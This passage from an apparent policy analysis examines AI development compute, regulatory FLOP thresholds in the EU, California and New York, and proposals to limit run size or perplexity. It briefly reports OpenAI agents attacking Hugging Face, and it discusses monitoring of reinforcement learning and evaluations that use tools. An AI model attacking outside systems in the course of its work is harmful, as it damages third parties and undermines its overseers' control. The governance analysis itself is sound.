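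Past growth rates give this view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If those rates held over the same period, experiments near the size of the largest run became scarcer worldwide, yet methods kept improving. But each company needs enough of these experiments of its own, and leading companies may have kept their number steady by raising more money and taking a larger portion of the world's chips.

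Studies from 2026 have not settled the dispute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They cite estimates that, once AI research is fully automated, a 1% improvement in AI software would lead to a further improvement of 1.2% to 1.9%. If nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. According to the limited data available, however, software improvements alone can't produce this speedup if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

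Cunningham and colleagues approach the question differently. They ask how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They assume that 1% more research effort makes methods 1% more efficient, and that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. That is

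4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point.

Even this is probably too high. Todd reports Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain was about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that making its researchers four times as productive would less than double the overall rate of progress, adding under 4.5% per point. Progress would rise less than productivity partly because research needs compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so progress could still cross the threshold later.

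Another theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI can replace human thinking in research. It omits limits on training and experiment compute, and leaves for future work the question of how companies divide compute among research uses.

Data from inside the companies would help more than another model. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. They also propose a much cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

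## What the shares mean for rules based on compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI developers when the compute used to train a single model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If final training runs take only 10% to 25% of development compute, most of a company's research compute falls outside these counts. How much depends on what each law counts as training.

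### What counts towards a threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

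SB 53 has a much shorter rule. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The RAISE Act has the same wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| Computing work | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
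| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data that anyone can access | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Don't count | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned pretraining runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose answers teach this one | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
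| Evaluations and safety testing | Don't count | Not mentioned |

Read literally, the American rule leaves out experiments, because an experiment is neither the original run nor a modification of it. It is less clear whether the rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The Commission's other rules suggest that the compute used in an abandoned run counts only if the developer continues from the parameters that run had reached, because the Commission includes the training of any existing parameters built into a model. If the developer starts again from scratch, the failed run contributed only lessons for its staff, which don't count.

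The EU rule on synthetic data can add a lot to the total. Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generation takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so producing all the text takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on the tokens the developer kept takes only 3 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer made the text public, the compute used to generate it would no longer count.

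The exception for larger "teacher" models leaves a gap. A company could train a very large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one for release. Only the compute used to generate the answers and train the smaller model would count towards the released model's total. The American laws close part of this gap, because they apply once a developer starts training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it never releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally.

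The EU rules are the furthest along. They have imposed duties on developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

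The threshold dates from 2023. Article 51 of the law (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

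California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the law's definitions. The RAISE Act takes effect the same day, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Two days of OpenAI's chips

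OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation, the whole fleet would reach the American threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 170,000 seconds,

or about two days. That is 80 million chip-hours, roughly 0.5% of what the fleet provides in a year. The EU threshold would take less than five hours.

A real run would use fewer chips for longer. The next table shows what 10²⁶ FLOP requires at the same utilisation. Its power figures are based on H100s drawing 1,450 watts each, including networking.

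| Length of the run | H100s needed | Part of a fleet of 1.7 million | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.7 million | 100% | 2,500 megawatts |
| 30 days | 111,000 | 6.6% | 162 megawatts |
| 90 days | 37,000 | 2.2% | 54 megawatts |
| 9 months | 12,000 | 0.7% | 18 megawatts |

Outsiders couldn't detect the 90-day run from a company's total chips or power. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's fleet is about 25 times the size of the cluster the run needs. Watching a single building wouldn't reveal the run either, because training and serving customers look the same from outside.

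For the largest companies, though, a regulator doesn't need to detect the run. OpenAI's estimated 7.9 billion chip-hours in 2025 come to about 10²⁸ FLOP at 35% utilisation, so any training run that used more than 1% of them passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A regulator could reasonably presume that a company this size has crossed it and ask the company to prove otherwise.

Smaller companies are harder to judge by their chip counts. One with 12,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, but it could also spend those months on hundreds of experiments. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 could reach the EU threshold in about five and a half months. Chip counts can rule out companies with too little computing power to cross a threshold, but confirming that any other company has crossed one requires its own job records.

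In practice the EU relies on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from November 2026 in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. An outsider would struggle to come close to that precision. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's range for the number of chips alone spans a factor of 2.5.

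### Why the laws count single runs

Training compute has a big practical advantage over tests of a model's abilities because a developer knows it early, while the tests have to wait until the model exists. Companies reserve chips for a large run months ahead, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

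A threshold on single runs also ties the duties to a particular model, which regulators can ask to have tested in a way that a year of experiments can't be. The rule is fairly easy to apply as well, since most developers can tell at once that they are far below the threshold. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and setting a high FLOP count is a simple way to do that.

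Denain and Wu point out that people discussing compute thresholds often consider only the final run. Z.ai shows how much this can matter. By their figures, it spent about $27 million on all its final runs over a year. At the midpoints of their assumptions for rent and utilisation, that pays for about 10²⁵ FLOP. This compute was divided among several models, so each was probably below the EU threshold. Z.ai's whole development budget would have paid for about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, or somewhat less if its experiments used chips less efficiently. A threshold on development compute would therefore have covered Z.ai, while a threshold on single runs probably doesn't.

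Defenders of the current rule can reply that the threshold is meant to identify models that need checking, so it doesn't have to measure research effort. If dangerous abilities appear mainly in models with very large training runs, it doesn't matter that the experiments used nine times as much compute. I think this reply holds for released models, but it is weaker when the danger comes from the research itself.

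 For example, AI agents that speed up a company's research might do so without any single run growing.

The second objection is that other developers can cheaply copy methods that were expensive to find. Earlier estimates suggest that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer about two years from now could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and distillation could make this possible sooner. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

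The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. Both procedures depend on testing models, so they lose some of the simplicity that made a FLOP count attractive. The definition of a frontier model in California's law doesn't include a similar power to designate models, but the state's legislature acknowledged that further legislation might be needed later for smaller or less advanced developers.

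Capability also comes from inference. A model that writes long reasoning steps, or makes many attempts at a problem, can outperform one that had more training. None of the three thresholds counts the compute that customers use this way. They do count the reinforcement learning needed to teach a model to reason well, which partly makes up for the omission. This made little difference for the first reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning used very little compute, but it matters more as companies put more compute into that stage. Developers can also test a model with a lot of inference compute before release, but they have to guess how much users will be willing to pay for.

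### What a limit on the largest run would restrain

The thresholds in these laws trigger duties but don't forbid any run. A limit on run size would be a much stronger measure, and OpenAI imposed something like one on itself in August 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence indicated that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, "while we conduct smaller-scale training and evaluations", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

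OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the run on hold. A ban on all training would have prevented that. But "smaller-scale" has no number attached, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the work that continued used 1% or 90% as much compute as the paused run.

OpenAI's other restrictions depended on what a model could do and what it had access to. It paused research workloads of any size in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. These measures covered much of the development compute that a limit on the largest run would not have covered.

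The simple model of experiments and run size roughly shows what a lasting limit would do. Suppose a company has 100 units of development compute and uses 10 for its final run and 90 for experiments. Suppose also that doubling the experiments doubles the efficiency of its methods, and that its total compute quadruples in a year.

| | Final run | Experiments | Result compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
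| At the start | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| A year later, no limit | 40 | 360 | 16 times |
| A year later, run limited to 10 | 10 | 390 | 4.3 times |

With the limit, the company still makes about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale as it would without it. If experiments bring lower returns (e = 0.62), the result grows 2.5-fold with the limit and 9.5-fold without it, so the company makes about 40% as much progress. The limit slows the company considerably, but the company can still make plenty of improvements with the compute the limit doesn't cover.

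When the limit ends, the company can immediately do a 40-unit run, using methods it developed with 390 units of experiments instead of 360. In this model it catches up completely. The limit's real effect would probably be larger, since a team can't learn everything from small runs that it would from large ones. Still, a temporary limit mostly just delays large runs, and its value depends on what developers and regulators do in the meantime.

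### Limiting or reporting all development compute

A limit on total development compute would cover experiments, unreleased models and final runs together, so a company couldn't get around it by moving chips from one to another. But it would be hard to decide what counts as development, particularly at a company like Anthropic that runs research and customer services on the same chips. A company close to its limit would have an incentive to classify borderline work as inference.

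Such a limit would also restrict safety research, which uses the same chips. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. If that counted as development, a company at its limit would have to run fewer experiments in order to monitor its models properly. Exempting safety work would solve this, but companies could then also argue about what counts as safety work.

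A limit on all of a company's chips would avoid these arguments. Outsiders could check it roughly, since Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's fleet is within about 30% of its central estimate in either direction. But it would restrict serving customers just as much as research. Regulators therefore face a choice between limiting the total fleet, which outsiders can measure best, and limiting the size of a single run, which is more closely related to what a model can do but which only the company knows.

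Reporting requirements don't directly restrict companies, but they would help regulators see how much research a threshold on single runs leaves out. The measure of research compute that Anthropic proposed in September would provide the total. Regulators could compare it with figures for the few largest runs to see whether a limit on run size was covering a shrinking share of research compute.

The RAISE bill, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, came close to a broader measure. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). That total could include several training runs but not experiments. The test made little difference for models that qualified as frontier by size, because each of those had to have cost more than $100 million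 in compute.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version of the law instead uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easier to check, but it is a poor guide to how much research a company does. A well-funded company with few customers could train one of the world's largest models and still avoid the heavier duties.

### Limiting perplexity

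In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models on this measure and agree not to go beyond a certain level until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods for checking a model's written reasoning.

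A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. OpenAI published scores measured on its own internal code. thezvi reports that Microsoft, which has access to the same test data, added a score for its MAI-2 Base model. The last column shows the constant probability that would produce each score, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

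| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Perplexity deals well with the objection about copied methods. A company that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute reports a tenth of the FLOP, but the model's perplexity stays the same. Partly for this reason, a METR employee quoted in thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing development than compute alone. It should also be easier to check than compute, because an auditor would need access to the pretrained model and text the developer had never seen, but no job records.

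The measure has a serious gap, which Pachocki acknowledges, because reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, while GPT-4.5 scores better than both. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2. Training compute has a similar problem, since GPT-5 probably took less of it than GPT-4.5, but a FLOP count at least grows when a company does more reinforcement learning.

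Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.00. Both predict the passage equally well, since 250 × 0.80 and 200 × 1.00 equal 200. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens, which removes the difference. Companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

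It is also unclear how closely abilities follow the score. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so choosing 0.70 as a limit would be largely a guess. Mowshowitz doubts that lower perplexity alone explains the mathematical results, because OpenAI's other methods were improving at the same time.

A perplexity limit would probably reduce the share of compute that goes to pretraining. As methods improved, a company could reach the limit with ever smaller pretraining runs and use the chips it saved for reinforcement learning and inference, which could keep making its models more capable without changing their perplexity scores. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The other measurements would have to cover post-training to restrain a company that moved its compute there.
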